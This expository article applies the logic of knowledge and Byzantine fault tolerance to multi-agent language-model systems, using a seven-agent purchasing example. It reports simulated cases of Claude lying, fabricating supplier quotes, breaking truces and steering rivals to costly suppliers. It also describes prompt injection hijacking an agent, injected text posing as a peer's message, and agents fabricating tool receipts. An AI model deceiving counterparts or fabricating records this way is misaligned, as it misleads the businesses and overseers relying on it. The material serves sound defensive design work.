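# Detecting faulty peers in multi-agent AI systems: what an agent can know over unreliable, asynchronous channels

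## What it means for one agent to know that another is faulty

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, many running on large language models, that divide a task and coordinate by exchanging messages. Each program sees only its own part of what happens and depends on the others for the rest. Computer scientists call any group of networked participants with a common goal a distributed system, and since the 1980s some of them have used formal logic to work out what one participant can know about the others. Their work is relevant to AI agents because an agent often has to act on what a peer tells it, even though the peer may be broken, compromised or lying, and the channel between them may deliver messages late or never.

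Suppose a company buys its supplies through seven agents. A is a coordinator that assigns work and decides what to buy. B searches for suppliers. C, D, E and F can also look up suppliers and check offers. G is a payment tool, which counts as an agent because an agent here is anything that sends and receives messages. The company's engineers assume that at most two of the seven will go wrong in any one execution. A asks B about the cheapest supplier of printer paper, and B answers that this supplier has closed.

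A would receive the same words from B in any of several cases. The supplier may have closed. If it is still trading, B may have read a web page containing text that it mistook for instructions, an attack called prompt injection. B may have malfunctioned, for instance by confusing two companies with similar names. Or B may be lying because something in its training or instructions rewards it for sending business elsewhere.

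Lying belongs on A's list of possible explanations, because AI agents have lied in simulations. In a simulated contest between AI-run vending machines, set up by the testing company Andon Labs, Anthropic's model Claude "deliberately directed competitors to expensive suppliers" and denied it several simulated months later, as Futurism reported in February 2026. In another Andon Labs test, Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival agents, while GPT broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Both simulations rewarded profit, so they don't show how often purchasing agents lie in ordinary use.

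### Runs and local histories

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the standard way to make A's problem precise. It starts with a run, which is one complete possible execution of the whole system, including every action by every agent, every message, and whether and when each message arrives. A point, written (r, t), is the run r at time t. At each point, every agent has a local history, which consists of its starting state, the messages it has sent and received so far, and its clock readings if it has a clock. For a language-model agent, the local history would include its instructions, the messages and tool outputs it has received, its own past outputs, and any log it can consult. The agent has no access to anything else in the run, including what B actually saw on the web.

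A system, in this approach, is a set of runs, R, containing every execution that the designer regards as possible. Two points are indistinguishable to A if A has the same local history at both. The definition of knowledge, with K for "knows" and φ for any fact, is then:

K_A φ holds at (r, t) if and only if φ holds at every point (r′, t′) of R where A has the same local history as at (r, t).

A knows a fact when the fact is true in every possible situation consistent with A's local history. If the fact is false in even one of those situations, A does not know it.

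Suppose exactly four runs fit what A has recorded, one for each explanation of B's reply, and A is working properly in all of them.

| Fact | B reports truly | Web page hijacks B | B malfunctions | B lies | Does A know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has recorded the reply "closed" | true | true | true | true | yes |
| B sent that reply | true | true | true | true | yes |
| The supplier has closed | true | false | false | false | no |
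| The supplier is open | false | true | true | true | no |
| B is faulty | false | true | true | true | no |
| B is correct | true | false | false | false | no |
| A web page hijacked B | false | true | false | false | no |
| The supplier has closed, or B is faulty | true | true | true | true | yes |

A knows that either the supplier has closed or B is faulty, and possibly both, but it can't tell which. Much of what an agent can know about its peers has this form: either something surprising is true or a peer is faulty.

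Under the definition, an improbable run counts as much as a common one, so B being at fault in three of the four runs does not make a fault 75 per cent likely. Halpern and Moses note that one can also put a probability measure on the set of runs. A could then ask how likely B is to be faulty, but that is different from asking whether A knows it.

What A knows also depends on which runs the designer includes in R. The designer could add a fifth run in which a vandal puts a false closure notice on the supplier's website and B, whose job is to report what such pages say, reports it accurately. In that run the supplier is open and B has done nothing wrong, so A would no longer know even the last fact in the table, although nothing in A's record has changed. A claim that an agent "knows" something about a peer is therefore also a claim about which executions can occur, and the second claim is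 often easier to attack.

This notion of knowledge differs from the everyday one. What an agent knows is always true, because the actual situation is among those that fit its local history. The agent also need not be aware of what it knows, or even be capable of awareness. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a bed lamp. A switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is dark. In the "on" position, it knows that the lamp is lit only if the system has no run in which the bulb has burnt out. By the same standard, a language model that writes "I know B has been compromised" knows this only if B has been compromised in every run that fits the model's history.

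The definition also ignores how hard the reasoning is. An agent knows whatever follows from its local history, even if no computer could work it out in time. If the analysis shows that A cannot know something, replacing A's model with a more intelligent one will not help, because the new model would have the same record and the same set of fitting runs. Only more information, or a smaller set of possible runs, can help. If A does know something, a weak model may still fail to notice, so Moses gives the designer two jobs, getting the knowledge to the agent and making sure the agent detects that it has it. Memory also matters, because Halpern and Moses allow an agent's view to be coarser than its full history. A language model whose context window has dropped last week's messages has such a view, and it knows less because more runs fit what it has left.

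### From crashes to arbitrary faults

An agent's protocol specifies which actions it may take given its local history. The agent is correct until it first departs from its protocol or misperceives an event, and it is faulty from then on.

*Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Fruzsa, 2024) sets out the usual scale of faults. In a crash, an agent stops operating, possibly halfway through a step. For example, G might debit the account and stop before it sends the receipt. In an omission failure, an agent keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. An agent with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. If B has such a fault, it may send false messages, and it may also equivocate, telling A that the supplier has closed and telling C that it is open.

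What A can know from the reply depends on which of these faults the designer assumes are possible. If B could only crash or omit messages, it would never send a false one. The table would then exclude the runs in which a web page hijacks B, B malfunctions or B lies, and A would know from the reply that the supplier had closed. A lacks this knowledge only because the designer allows for Byzantine faults.

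The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which compares the components of a computer system to generals besieging a city, some of them traitors. Their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, described such faults without using the name. Before that paper, according to Lamport, people generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

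"The Byzantine Generals Problem" makes its simplest argument with a commander and two lieutenants. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying about the order, or the commander is a traitor who gave the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases, so if he is loyal, he can conclude that one of the other two is a traitor, but not which. A would be in the same position if B reported that the supplier was closed and C reported that B had told it the opposite.

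*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what agents can know when faults are arbitrary. In its model, a faulty agent can take any action regardless of its protocol. It can also observe events that never happened, such as the arrival of a message that nobody sent, and it can have false memories, doing one thing and recording another. The vending-machine denial that Futurism described would fit either a lie or a false memory, and the deceived competitors could not tell which.

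Kuznets and colleagues do not model motive. They represent both a malfunctioning agent, which tries to follow its protocol and fails, and a malicious one, which pretends to follow it, as interference by the environment. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) similarly treats hallucination and deliberate manipulation by language models as indistinguishable to the other agents. It defines Byzantine agents to include both adversarial agents and those that follow the prescribed protocol but give wrong or noisy answers, and reserves the word "faulty" for honest errors. This definition classifies some agents differently from the older one. If B's protocol is to report its best guess about a supplier, and the guess is wrong, B has still followed its protocol, so it is correct under the older definition but Byzantine under the newer one.

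### How many agents can fail

The total number of agents is n, and f is the assumed maximum number that become faulty in one run. In the purchasing system, n is 7 and f is 2. Any of the seven agents may fail, including A, but no run in R has more than two faulty agents.

That exclusion lets A draw conclusions from other agents' reports. Suppose B, C and D each look up the supplier for themselves and each tell A directly that it has closed. If the report were false, all three would have to be faulty, which no run allows. An agent therefore needs at least f + 1 direct confirmations, since f of them could be false, a rule that Kuznets and colleagues call folklore. The rule presupposes that A's own record of the three messages is sound. Lamport and colleagues showed that a harder task requires a larger number. If m generals may be traitors and the sender fully controls the content of each message,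 the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing on an order only if there are at least 3m + 1 generals in all, or seven when there are two traitors.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents. Classical methods, according to the survey, assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, whereas these agents give variable outputs and go wrong gradually. The methods also assume a fixed, known number of faulty agents, such as f = 2, but in a deployed system that number can grow as a malicious prompt spreads between agents or a compromised software component takes effect.

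Part of this goes too far, at least against the knowledge analysis. Kuznets and colleagues allow protocols that give an agent a choice of actions, so variable output is not a problem in itself. Their f limits the total number of agents that become faulty during a run, whether all at once or one after another, so a spreading infection fits the model as long as it stays within that limit. The objection to the number itself is much stronger. If all the agents in the purchasing system run on the same underlying model, a web page that hijacks B could also hijack C, D and E, and then f = 2 was wrong. The actual execution then lies outside R, and everything A "knew" because of the bound may be false. An engineer who assumes f = 2 should be able to explain what keeps a third agent from failing for the same reason as the first two.

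### What the channel may do

Faulty agents and unreliable channels are separate problems. In his note on the 1982 paper, which concerns traitorous generals, Lamport contrasts it with an older puzzle in which two loyal generals must agree on a plan through messengers who might never arrive. A deployed agent can face both problems at once, and Kuznets and colleagues model both.

Their system is asynchronous: the agents share no clock, and there is no upper limit on how long a message takes or how slowly an agent works. Their channels are also unreliable, so messages can be lost or arrive out of order. If B sends "closed" on Monday and "open again" on Tuesday, A may receive the two in reverse. A's record of a message contains the sender and the content but not the time of sending, so A cannot distinguish a stale "closed" from a fresh one unless the text itself carries a date. A correct agent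 may also be slow or sit idle for a while, so A cannot conclude from a missing answer alone that F has crashed.

The channel cannot, however, invent messages. A correct agent receives a message from B only if B sent it, whether or not B followed its protocol in doing so. A can therefore know that B sent the reply, which is the second line of the table.

Lamport and colleagues assumed much more. In their basic setting, every message arrives correctly, the receiver knows who sent it, and the receiver can detect that a message is missing. Only the guarantee about the sender carries over to an asynchronous system with unreliable channels, and in a language-model system the designer has to build it in. If the software pastes all replies into one text for A, B's reply can include a passage that appears to come from G. Unless something outside the text establishes who sent each message, the designer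 has to add runs with forged senders to R, and A then knows less than the table shows.

An example from Moses, adapted here to purchasing, shows how much an agent's knowledge depends on such assumptions. A sends G an order at time 1, and G receives it at time 2. If messages can get lost or take longer, A does not know at time 2 that the order has arrived, because in another run that looks the same to A, it has not. If every message in every run takes exactly one time step, A does know, without needing a receipt. The events are the same in both cases, and only the other possible runs differ.

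### Origins of the method

Halpern and Moses first presented their analysis at a conference in 1984. They built on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 account of knowledge, in which someone knows something if it holds in every world they consider possible. Halpern and Moses were mainly concerned with common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, set out the framework of runs and systems that the later work builds on.

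For a long time this research did not fully cover arbitrary faults. Fruzsa points out that several papers with "Byzantine" in the title deal only with crashes and lost messages. Kuznets and colleagues name two examples, a 1990 paper by Cynthia Dwork and Moses and a 2001 paper by Halpern, Moses and Orli Waarts. Fruzsa found only one earlier attempt at the general case, from 1989, and it limited faulty agents to behavior that could also occur in some correct execution. An engineer who wants to apply one of these older results to a hijacked agent should check which faults it covers, since a theorem about peers that fall silent does not apply to peers that send false reports.

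### Knowing before acting

Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle links knowledge to action. If a fact φ is a necessary condition for agent i to perform an action, then i must also know φ to perform it.

His example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with good credit. Alice has good credit, but when she asks for money, the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank and turns her away. The bank's rule depends only on the state of her account, but the machine has to refuse because it would have the same information in another possible run where the customer lacks good credit and paying out would break the rule.

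The proof is the same argument in general form. Suppose the company allows A to buy from a more expensive supplier only if the cheapest one has closed, and suppose A does so at some point without knowing that it has closed. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point at which A has the same local history and the cheapest supplier is open. A's choice depends only on its local history, so A buys from the more expensive supplier there too, and breaks the rule. Moses's theorem needs that premise about A's choice. Halpern and Moses make it hold for randomised agents, such as language models that pick their words partly at random, by counting the random draws as part of the local history. The argument then still works, provided that the draws are independent of whether the supplier is open.

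Under this rule, A may not switch suppliers on B's word, even in the run where B is telling the truth. If the company also has a rule that A may cut B off only if B is faulty, A may not cut B off either. Unless A does nothing, it breaks a rule in some possible run. Careful prompting cannot fix this, because the problem comes from the rules and the information A receives.

The engineers can instead tie the action to something in A's own record, such as "B has reported that the supplier closed". Kuznets and colleagues show that an agent's record of what it has perceived can always serve as a precondition, though not necessarily a reliable one. A can always follow such a rule, but in three of the table's four runs it will overpay as a result. A rule that requires reports from three agents who have each checked for themselves is just as easy to follow and much more reliable, as long as no more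 than two agents are faulty. But A is one of the seven agents that may fail, and a faulty A could have a record of three reports that nobody sent. The researchers who extended the analysis to Byzantine faults therefore replace knowledge, as the condition for acting, with a weaker notion they call belief. A believes a statement when it knows that, if A itself is correct, the statement is true.

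## What no agent can know, however many messages it receives

If A has recorded three reports that a supplier has closed, and at most two agents can be faulty, the supplier has closed unless A itself is faulty. The table in the previous section assumed that A was working properly in every run. If the designer also allows for runs in which A is faulty, A can know almost nothing about its peers, however many messages it receives.

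Kuznets and colleagues reached this result in 2019 by formalizing the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment from philosophy, in which a brain receives artificial signals and mistakes them for ordinary life. Fruzsa gives the full proof.

### A second run with the same record

The proof starts from any run r, any agent (here A) and any time t after the start. It then builds another run, r′, by changing what happens in each round up to t:

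1. Whatever A really perceived in r, such as the arrival of a message, A only imagines in r′. The false perception leaves the same entry in A's local history as the real one.
2. Whatever A really did in r, it does not do in r′, but it records having done it.
3. Any faults that A already had in r carry over.
4. All the other agents stay in their starting states. They do nothing and perceive nothing.

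A's local history starts the same in both runs and gains the same entries in every round, so it is the same at time t. The entries match even in rounds when A woke up and nothing happened, because in r′ an event wakes A without letting it act and leaves the same blank entry.

In the purchasing system, the two runs might look like this:

| A's record in both runs | What happened in r | What happened in r′ |
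|---|---|---|
| Asked B, C and D to check the supplier | A asked them | A did nothing |
| Received "closed" from B, C and D | All three checked and replied | Nobody sent anything |
| Told G to pay a more expensive supplier | A told G to pay | A did nothing |
| Received a receipt from G | G paid and sent a receipt | G had not yet taken a step |

Run r can be one in which nothing goes wrong. If A then asks E to check the supplier as well, the question and the answer become two more entries in A's record, and there is another run in which A has the same two entries but both are false. Digital signatures don't help either, because A could also have imagined that it checked the signature and found it valid.

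The run r′ counts against A's knowledge only if the designer regards it as possible, so Fruzsa's proof needs some assumptions. A must be able to have any false perception in place of what really happened. The other agents must be able to pause without becoming faulty, as correct agents in an asynchronous system can, and also to become faulty without doing anything. Any finite beginning of a run that obeys the system's rules must have at least one permitted continuation. Finally, f must be at least 1, so that A may be faulty. The run r′ already obeys the rule that the channel cannot invent messages, because the channel delivers nothing in it.

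### Four kinds of fact

A knows a fact at time t in r only if the fact also holds at time t in r′. Fruzsa uses this to prove that there are four kinds of fact that A cannot know:

- **That an event really occurred.** No agent in r′ has really sent, received or observed anything, so A does not know that B sent its reply or that G paid.
- **That A is correct.** A is faulty in r′ from the first round.
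- **That B is faulty.** B has not taken a step in r′, so it is still correct.
- **That B is correct.** Here the proof uses a version of r′ in which B has a silent fault, one that involves no action and leaves no trace in any agent's record. A and B are then both faulty, so this part requires f to be at least 2.

Since f is 2 in the purchasing system, all four apply to A and to each of the other six agents that meets the same assumptions. All four hold in every run and at every moment after the start.

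Of the facts that A knew in the previous section's table, it still knows only that it has recorded the reply "closed". It no longer knows that B sent the reply. It also no longer knows that either the supplier has closed or B is faulty, because the supplier may be open and B correct, while A is faulty and has recorded a reply that B never sent. The most A can know is that the supplier has closed, or B is faulty, or A is faulty.

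In *A New Hope*, van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets derive the two conclusions about peers without building any runs. They start from the principles that no agent can know that it is correct, and that a faulty agent cannot know whether a particular peer is correct or faulty. Suppose A knew that B was faulty. A's knowledge depends only on its local history, so A would know this at every point where it has the same history. A is faulty at one of those points, since otherwise it would know that it was correct. But by the second principle, A does not know at that point that B is faulty, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that A cannot know that B is correct. In both cases, A cannot know because it cannot rule out that it is faulty itself.

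The principles do not apply to what an agent knows in advance, such as the laws of logic and the specification of the system. Agent A knows that at least five of the seven agents are correct, because no run in R has more than two faulty ones. But it can't know that any particular agent, including itself, is correct.

### Knowing one's own fault

The only fact about faults that an agent can sometimes learn from its record is that it is faulty itself. Suppose A's protocol allows it to order from a more expensive supplier only after it has recorded three reports of a closure, and A finds such an order in its record preceded by only one report. Either A placed the order and broke its protocol, or it did not place the order and its record is false. A is faulty in both cases, so it is faulty in every run that fits the record, which by definition means it knows that it is faulty.

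A can also infer from the assumed limit on faults that it has misperceived a message. Suppose A's record contains one message each from B, C and D that no correct sender could have sent. If A had received all three, three of its peers would be faulty, which is more than the limit allows. A must therefore have misperceived at least one of the messages.

If A finds no mismatch between its actions and its protocol, it still cannot rule out that it is faulty, because its record also fits r′, where A imagined everything consistently.

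This exception explains why the result about a peer's correctness requires f to be at least 2. If at most one agent could fail, an agent that discovered its own fault would know that all the others were correct. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that if f is 1, forbidding a faulty agent from ever knowing that a peer is correct would mean that no agent could ever know that it is faulty. This would rule out agents that detect and repair their own faults. In the purchasing system, where f is 2, an agent that discovers its own fault still has to allow for another faulty agent among the other six.

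### Perfect clocks do not help

In the proof, the other agents sit idle while A imagines its correspondence, and they remain correct because an asynchronous system puts no limit on how slow a correct agent may be. *The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) found that stricter timing does not remove the problem. The paper adds assumptions to the model, including reliable channels, limits on message delay, and agents that work in lock-step, all acting in the same rounds as if they shared a perfect clock. Even with these clocks, an agent cannot rule out being a brain in a vat.

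The example suggests why. If B must act in every round to remain correct, it can do so in the alternative run. B, C and D could all check the supplier on time and report that it is open, while A, which is faulty, records three replies of "closed". A's clock could be right throughout. Clocks let a correct agent learn something from a peer's silence, but A cannot know that it is correct.

*Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) therefore describes the result as applying to a wide range of systems, both asynchronous and synchronous. A faster and more reliable message service reduces the number of ways the channel can fail, but it does not eliminate the runs in which the receiving agent misperceives what arrives.

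### Is this only scepticism?

One might object that this doesn't need a theorem, since people make decisions even though they can't rule out being brains in vats. The definition of knowledge also gives a run in which A has imagined weeks of correspondence before any other agent has taken a step the same weight as a run in which everything works, even though the first is extremely unlikely.

The objection fairly describes the extreme run, but the result differs from general scepticism because it depends on what the designer assumes. If f is 0, every agent knows that all the agents are correct. If A can crash or lose messages but cannot misperceive anything, then A's record is sound, and A knows that B sent its reply. A does not know this if there is even one possible run in which A misread B's reply and everything else was normal, so the result does not require a run in which A imagined everything.

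The result also affects the company's rule that A may switch to a more expensive supplier only if the cheapest one has closed. Moses's principle requires A to know about the closure before it switches. A cannot know this even if all six other agents report it, so it can follow the rule only by never switching. The rule has to change, and the obvious fix is to apply it only while A is correct.

That change removes the extreme run from consideration, so whatever A still cannot establish afterwards has nothing to do with brains in vats.

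### Belief

Kuznets traces the notion of belief, introduced at the end of the previous section, to a 1988 paper by Moses, who later developed it with Yoav Shoham under the name "defeasible knowledge". In symbols, where the operator B with a subscript is not to be confused with agent B:

B_A φ = K_A(correct_A → φ)

A believes φ if and only if φ holds in every run that fits A's record and in which A is not faulty.

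Suppose A has recorded direct reports from B, C and D that the supplier has closed, and that a correct agent reports a closure only if it has happened. In the remaining runs A is correct, so all three agents really sent their reports. By the f + 1 rule, the supplier has closed in every one of those runs, so A believes that it has closed. If only B and C had reported, the remaining runs would include one in which both are faulty and the supplier is open, so A would not believe that it has closed.

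The condition "if A is correct" must be part of what A knows. A can know that, if it is correct, the supplier has closed. If the condition is moved outside, the statement becomes "If A is correct, then it knows that the supplier has closed", which is false whenever A is correct, because even a correct A cannot know that the supplier has closed. Fruzsa points out that this version would therefore be no help.

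A belief can be false only if the agent that holds it is faulty. An agent always knows what it believes, because its beliefs depend only on its record. A can therefore follow the rule "switch suppliers only if you believe that the cheapest one has closed". As long as A is correct, it switches only if the supplier has in fact closed. If A is faulty, the rule might not prevent a wrong purchase, but no rule could guarantee what a faulty agent does.

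Under this definition, every agent believes that it is correct, because the definition excludes all the runs in which it isn't. This belief is therefore not evidence that the agent is correct. An agent that knows it is faulty believes every statement, true or false, because no runs remain to contradict it. Fruzsa therefore proposes a stricter condition, "credence", for agents that malfunction but are not malicious, which requires that the agent believes φ and does not know that it is faulty. Under a rule based on credence, A would have to stop buying once it found the unauthorized order in its own record, however many reports of a closure it had.

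### Hope

Belief describes when A may act, but a description of what A learns from a single message needs something weaker. If B is correct, it says that the supplier has closed only if it believes so. If B is faulty, it may say so for any reason or none. Kuznets combines the two cases into what he and his colleagues call hope:

H_B φ = correct_B → K_B(correct_B → φ)

When A receives "closed" from B, it comes to believe only that if B is correct, then B believes φ. A does not yet believe anything new about the supplier, since B may be faulty.

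With reports from B, C and D, A believes three such conditional statements. At least one of the three senders is correct and therefore believes that the supplier has closed. A correct agent's beliefs are true, so the supplier has closed. This reasoning derives the rule of f + 1 confirmations from the definitions. A single message from B does not establish that the supplier has closed, but it rules out the case where B is correct and the supplier is still open.

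A faulty agent "hopes" for everything, even contradictions, because a conditional statement is true whenever its condition is false. The term "hope" therefore does not describe B's state of mind. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues formally define a faulty agent as one that hopes for a contradiction.

A rule for A's actions should refer to what A believes, not to what it hopes. The two coincide for a correct agent, but an agent may not know which of its own hopes hold, because some might hold only because it is faulty. By Moses's principle, it cannot use a condition that it does not know to hold. Hope is useful for describing what A can conclude about B.

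### What A can believe about its peers

Setting aside A's own faults restores many conclusions, but not all of them:

| Fact | Can A know it? | Can A believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A has recorded B's reply | yes | yes |
| At least five of the seven agents are correct | yes, by assumption | yes |
| B sent the reply | no | yes |
| The supplier has closed | no | yes, for example after three direct reports |
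| A is correct | no | always, but this means nothing |
| A is faulty | sometimes | only if A knows it |
| B is faulty | no | sometimes |
| B is correct | no | only by elimination |

*A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) notes that A can sometimes come to believe that a peer is faulty. Suppose B's protocol requires it to state a price in every offer, and A receives an offer from B without one. In every run where A is correct, B really sent that message and so broke its protocol. A therefore believes that B is faulty. A cannot draw the same conclusion from the reply "closed", even if it is false and B sent it maliciously, because a correct B would have sent the same message if the supplier had closed.

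No comparable message can show that B is correct. Kuznets and colleagues use a method that shows why, though they apply it to a different question. They take a run in which nobody is faulty and add silent faults to some of the observer's peers, up to the limit f. The observer stays correct and its record stays the same. In the purchasing system, for any run in which B has behaved perfectly, there is another run with the same messages in which B has already gone wrong in a way that has not affected A. For instance, B might have misread a web page yesterday but not yet acted on it. A year of good behaviour would not rule this out. It could be excellent statistical evidence that B is reliable, but it would not amount to belief as defined here.

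Unlike the conclusion about A's own faults, this one depends on a plausible run. Security engineers worry about peers that are compromised but have not yet shown it.

A can believe that B is correct only by attributing all f possible faults to other agents. If f is 2 and A believes that C and D are both faulty, it also believes that B, E, F and G are correct. A can also come to believe that B is correct without identifying the faulty agents. If C and D accuse each other of sending a forbidden message, at least one of them is faulty, whichever is telling the truth. If E and F also accuse each other, at least one of them is faulty too. The two pairs account for both possible faults, so A believes that B and G are correct.

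Reasoning by elimination is valid but dangerous, because it makes A most confident in the remaining agents just after it has found two faulty ones. If all the agents run on the same model, those two failures are a good reason to doubt that f is really 2.

To follow a rule such as "share the company's maximum price only with a correct agent", A would therefore need to know that B is correct, which it can almost never establish. A could follow the rule "do not share it with an agent that you believe is faulty", but this would let A share the price with a compromised B that had not yet revealed that it was faulty. If a leak would be expensive, it is safer to design the system so that B does not need the price.

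### False perceptions in language-model agents

The result depends on whether A can record things that did not happen. Language-model agents can do this in several ways, some of which fit the formal model better than others.

A fabricated tool result fits it closely. Suppose the model inside A writes a receipt in G's format without having called G, and the text stays in the model's context. A's record now includes a payment request that A never sent and a reply that G never gave, which are the same errors as in r′.

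Corrupted memory also fits it well. Some agents replace a long history with a model-written summary. If the summary lists reports of a closure from B, C and D, but D never replied, A has a false memory. A will correctly count three reports and reach a conclusion that the real messages did not support.

Injected text can make A faulty in two ways. If a web page contains a passage laid out as a message from D, A's software may file it as one, so that A records a message D never sent. Alternatively, A's record may correctly show that the passage came from a web page, but the model follows the instructions in it anyway. In this second case, A has perceived the page correctly but broken its protocol, and an auditor could find evidence of the fault in A's record.

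In Kuznets's framework, a faulty agent keeps the knowledge that its record supports but loses control of its actions, which the environment can choose freely. A language model, by contrast, acts on what is in its record, including injected text. The logs of a hijacked model may therefore contain more evidence of the cause than the theory guarantees. But a language model can also misread an accurate record, so its real position may be worse than the theorems imply.

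Another difference is how long a fault lasts. In earlier versions of this logic, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, an agent that becomes faulty stays faulty. Taken literally, this means a language model that misreads one price is faulty for the rest of the run, even if it makes no further mistakes. If each of the seven agents occasionally misreads something, more than two will soon be faulty in this sense, and the assumption that f is 2 will fail even without an attack. The designer has to decide which errors are serious enough to count, and whether a run lasts for one purchase or for a year.

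The designer also has to decide what counts as part of the agent. A language model usually runs inside ordinary software that passes messages to it and carries out its tool calls. If that software counts as part of A, its log of tool calls belongs to A's local history. A can then know that it is faulty if the model's context contains a receipt with no matching call in the log. A simple program can compare the two, which is better than having the model that made up the receipt check it.

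Alternatively, the designer can treat the surrounding software as a separate agent and assume that it may crash but never misperceives a message. The brain-in-a-vat result would not apply to that software, because its record is assumed to be sound. The software could count the reports from B, C and D and block any purchase without all three, whatever the model had hallucinated. An attacker who took control of the software could also falsify its log, so the designer would need good reasons to assume that this cannot happen.

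## Deciding what silence and delay can show

Suppose A asks F to check a price and has recorded no reply an hour later. F may have crashed, or it may still be working. The channel may have lost A's question or F's answer. An attacker may also have hijacked F, so that it finished the check but is withholding the result. A's local history contains the same entry, "asked F", in all five cases, and F is faulty in only two of them. Even if A assumes that it is not faulty itself, as it does throughout this section, it can believe neither that F is faulty nor that F is correct.

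However long A waits in an asynchronous system, a correct F might still answer a minute later, so waiting cannot establish that F has failed. Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov point out in *The Failure Detector Abstraction* that if the channel eventually delivers every message, A will eventually find out if it gave up on a working peer too early, but it will never get confirmation that it was right to give up.

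### News travels along messages

Chandy and Misra proved a general version of this in *How Processes Learn* (1985). A process chain is a sequence of events linked by messages. For example, if C receives a message from F and later sends one to A, there is a chain from F through C to A. Suppose F does not know a fact at 10:00, and by 11:00 A knows that F knows it. By their theorem, a process chain must run from F to A between those two times. If the fact concerns only F, such as whether F has finished a task, A must receive a message sent when the fact was already true.

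A crash is a fact about the crashed agent, F, alone, so other agents could learn of it only through a message F sent after crashing. But a crashed agent sends nothing. Asking another agent, C, doesn't help, because C would need the same message. Chandy and Misra used this argument to prove what engineers already generally accepted, that agents cannot detect a crash without timeouts.

They also showed that A cannot track a changing fact about F exactly, because A must be unsure of the fact while it is changing. A status page that lists F as "idle" therefore shows what F was doing when F last sent an update.

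The theorem gives only a necessary condition. A chain must exist for A to learn something, but A may still learn nothing from a chain that passes through a lying agent.

### When a missing message is information

If message delay has an upper limit, A can draw conclusions from silence. Suppose every message arrives within 5 seconds, and G's protocol requires it to refuse a bad payment order within 10 seconds of receiving it. Any refusal would reach A within 20 seconds (5 for the order to arrive, 10 for G to refuse it, and 5 for the refusal to return). If A has recorded no refusal 20 seconds after sending the order, G has accepted it. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) states the general rule: if a reliable sender must send a message whenever some condition is false, and the message has not arrived by the latest possible time, the receiver can infer that the condition is true.

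The inference works only if a message was possible. If G's protocol never sends refusals, A learns nothing from not receiving one. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) also shows why designers might want to use silence. In its example, a source informs a distant recipient through three intermediaries, two of which may crash, and messages to the recipient are expensive. A protocol that uses silence to convey the usual news costs 2 units when nothing fails, compared with 1,001 for an ordinary chain of messages. In other runs, the protocol that uses silence can cost as much as 3,003.

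If G can crash before it sends a refusal, A can conclude from silence only that G accepted the order or failed. If the link can lose messages, G may also have sent a refusal that never arrived. A payment system should therefore not treat silence as success. A receipt requires one extra message, but it means A does not have to guess.

Silence from several agents can restore the conclusion. Suppose C, D and E must each object if a supplier is still trading, and none of them objects in time. At most two agents are faulty (f = 2), so at least one of the three is correct, and the supplier has closed. Goren and Moses prove that silence from f + 1 agents is enough when the only faults are crashes. The same count works for arbitrary faults, but a single faulty agent can then block the conclusion by objecting falsely.

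The rule needs reliable channels, because Goren and Moses assume that only agents can fail. If D and E are faulty and the channel loses C's objection, A will wrongly conclude that the supplier has closed.

### Rounds in which silence reveals a fault

*The Persistence of False Memory* showed that perfect clocks do not free an agent from doubt about itself. It also proves that one agent can detect another's fault in a system with lock-step rounds, given a protocol that requires every agent to broadcast at least one message per round. If A receives its own broadcast but none from F, it believes that F is faulty. A needs to receive its own broadcast because this shows that the round took place.

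Besides keeping all correct agents in step, the rounds demand a lot:

- A correct agent must send each message to everyone.
- The channel must deliver every message, including messages to and from faulty agents.
- Each message must arrive in the round in which its sender sent it.

Under these conditions, slowness counts as a fault, and the channel cannot have caused a missing message. In a real network, though, a single lost message would make a correct F look faulty. The theorem also shows only that detection is possible in some run. A hijacked F passes this test if it broadcasts anything in every round.

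For the purchasing system, the main difficulty is the length of a round. If B may need two hours to search for suppliers, either every round lasts two hours or B must broadcast something in the meantime. The software around B's model could send "still searching" every minute. A would then detect a failure of that software within about a minute, but might not notice if the model itself were stuck.

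### Why agreement can take forever

Being unable to tell a slow agent from a crashed one also affects joint decisions, such as whether to keep or drop a supplier. In the consensus problem, every correct agent must eventually decide, no two may decide differently, and the decision must be one that some agent proposed. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that every consensus protocol for an asynchronous system has a possible run that never reaches a decision, even if at most one agent can fail.

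In outline, the proof calls a state open if both decisions are still possible, and then takes three steps:

1. **Some starting state is open.** Line up the starting states from "everyone proposes keep" to "everyone proposes drop", changing one agent's proposal at a time. If none were open, two neighbouring states would lead to opposite decisions. They differ in only one agent's proposal. If that agent crashes before it sends anything, the others have the same histories in both cases and must make the same decision, which is a contradiction.
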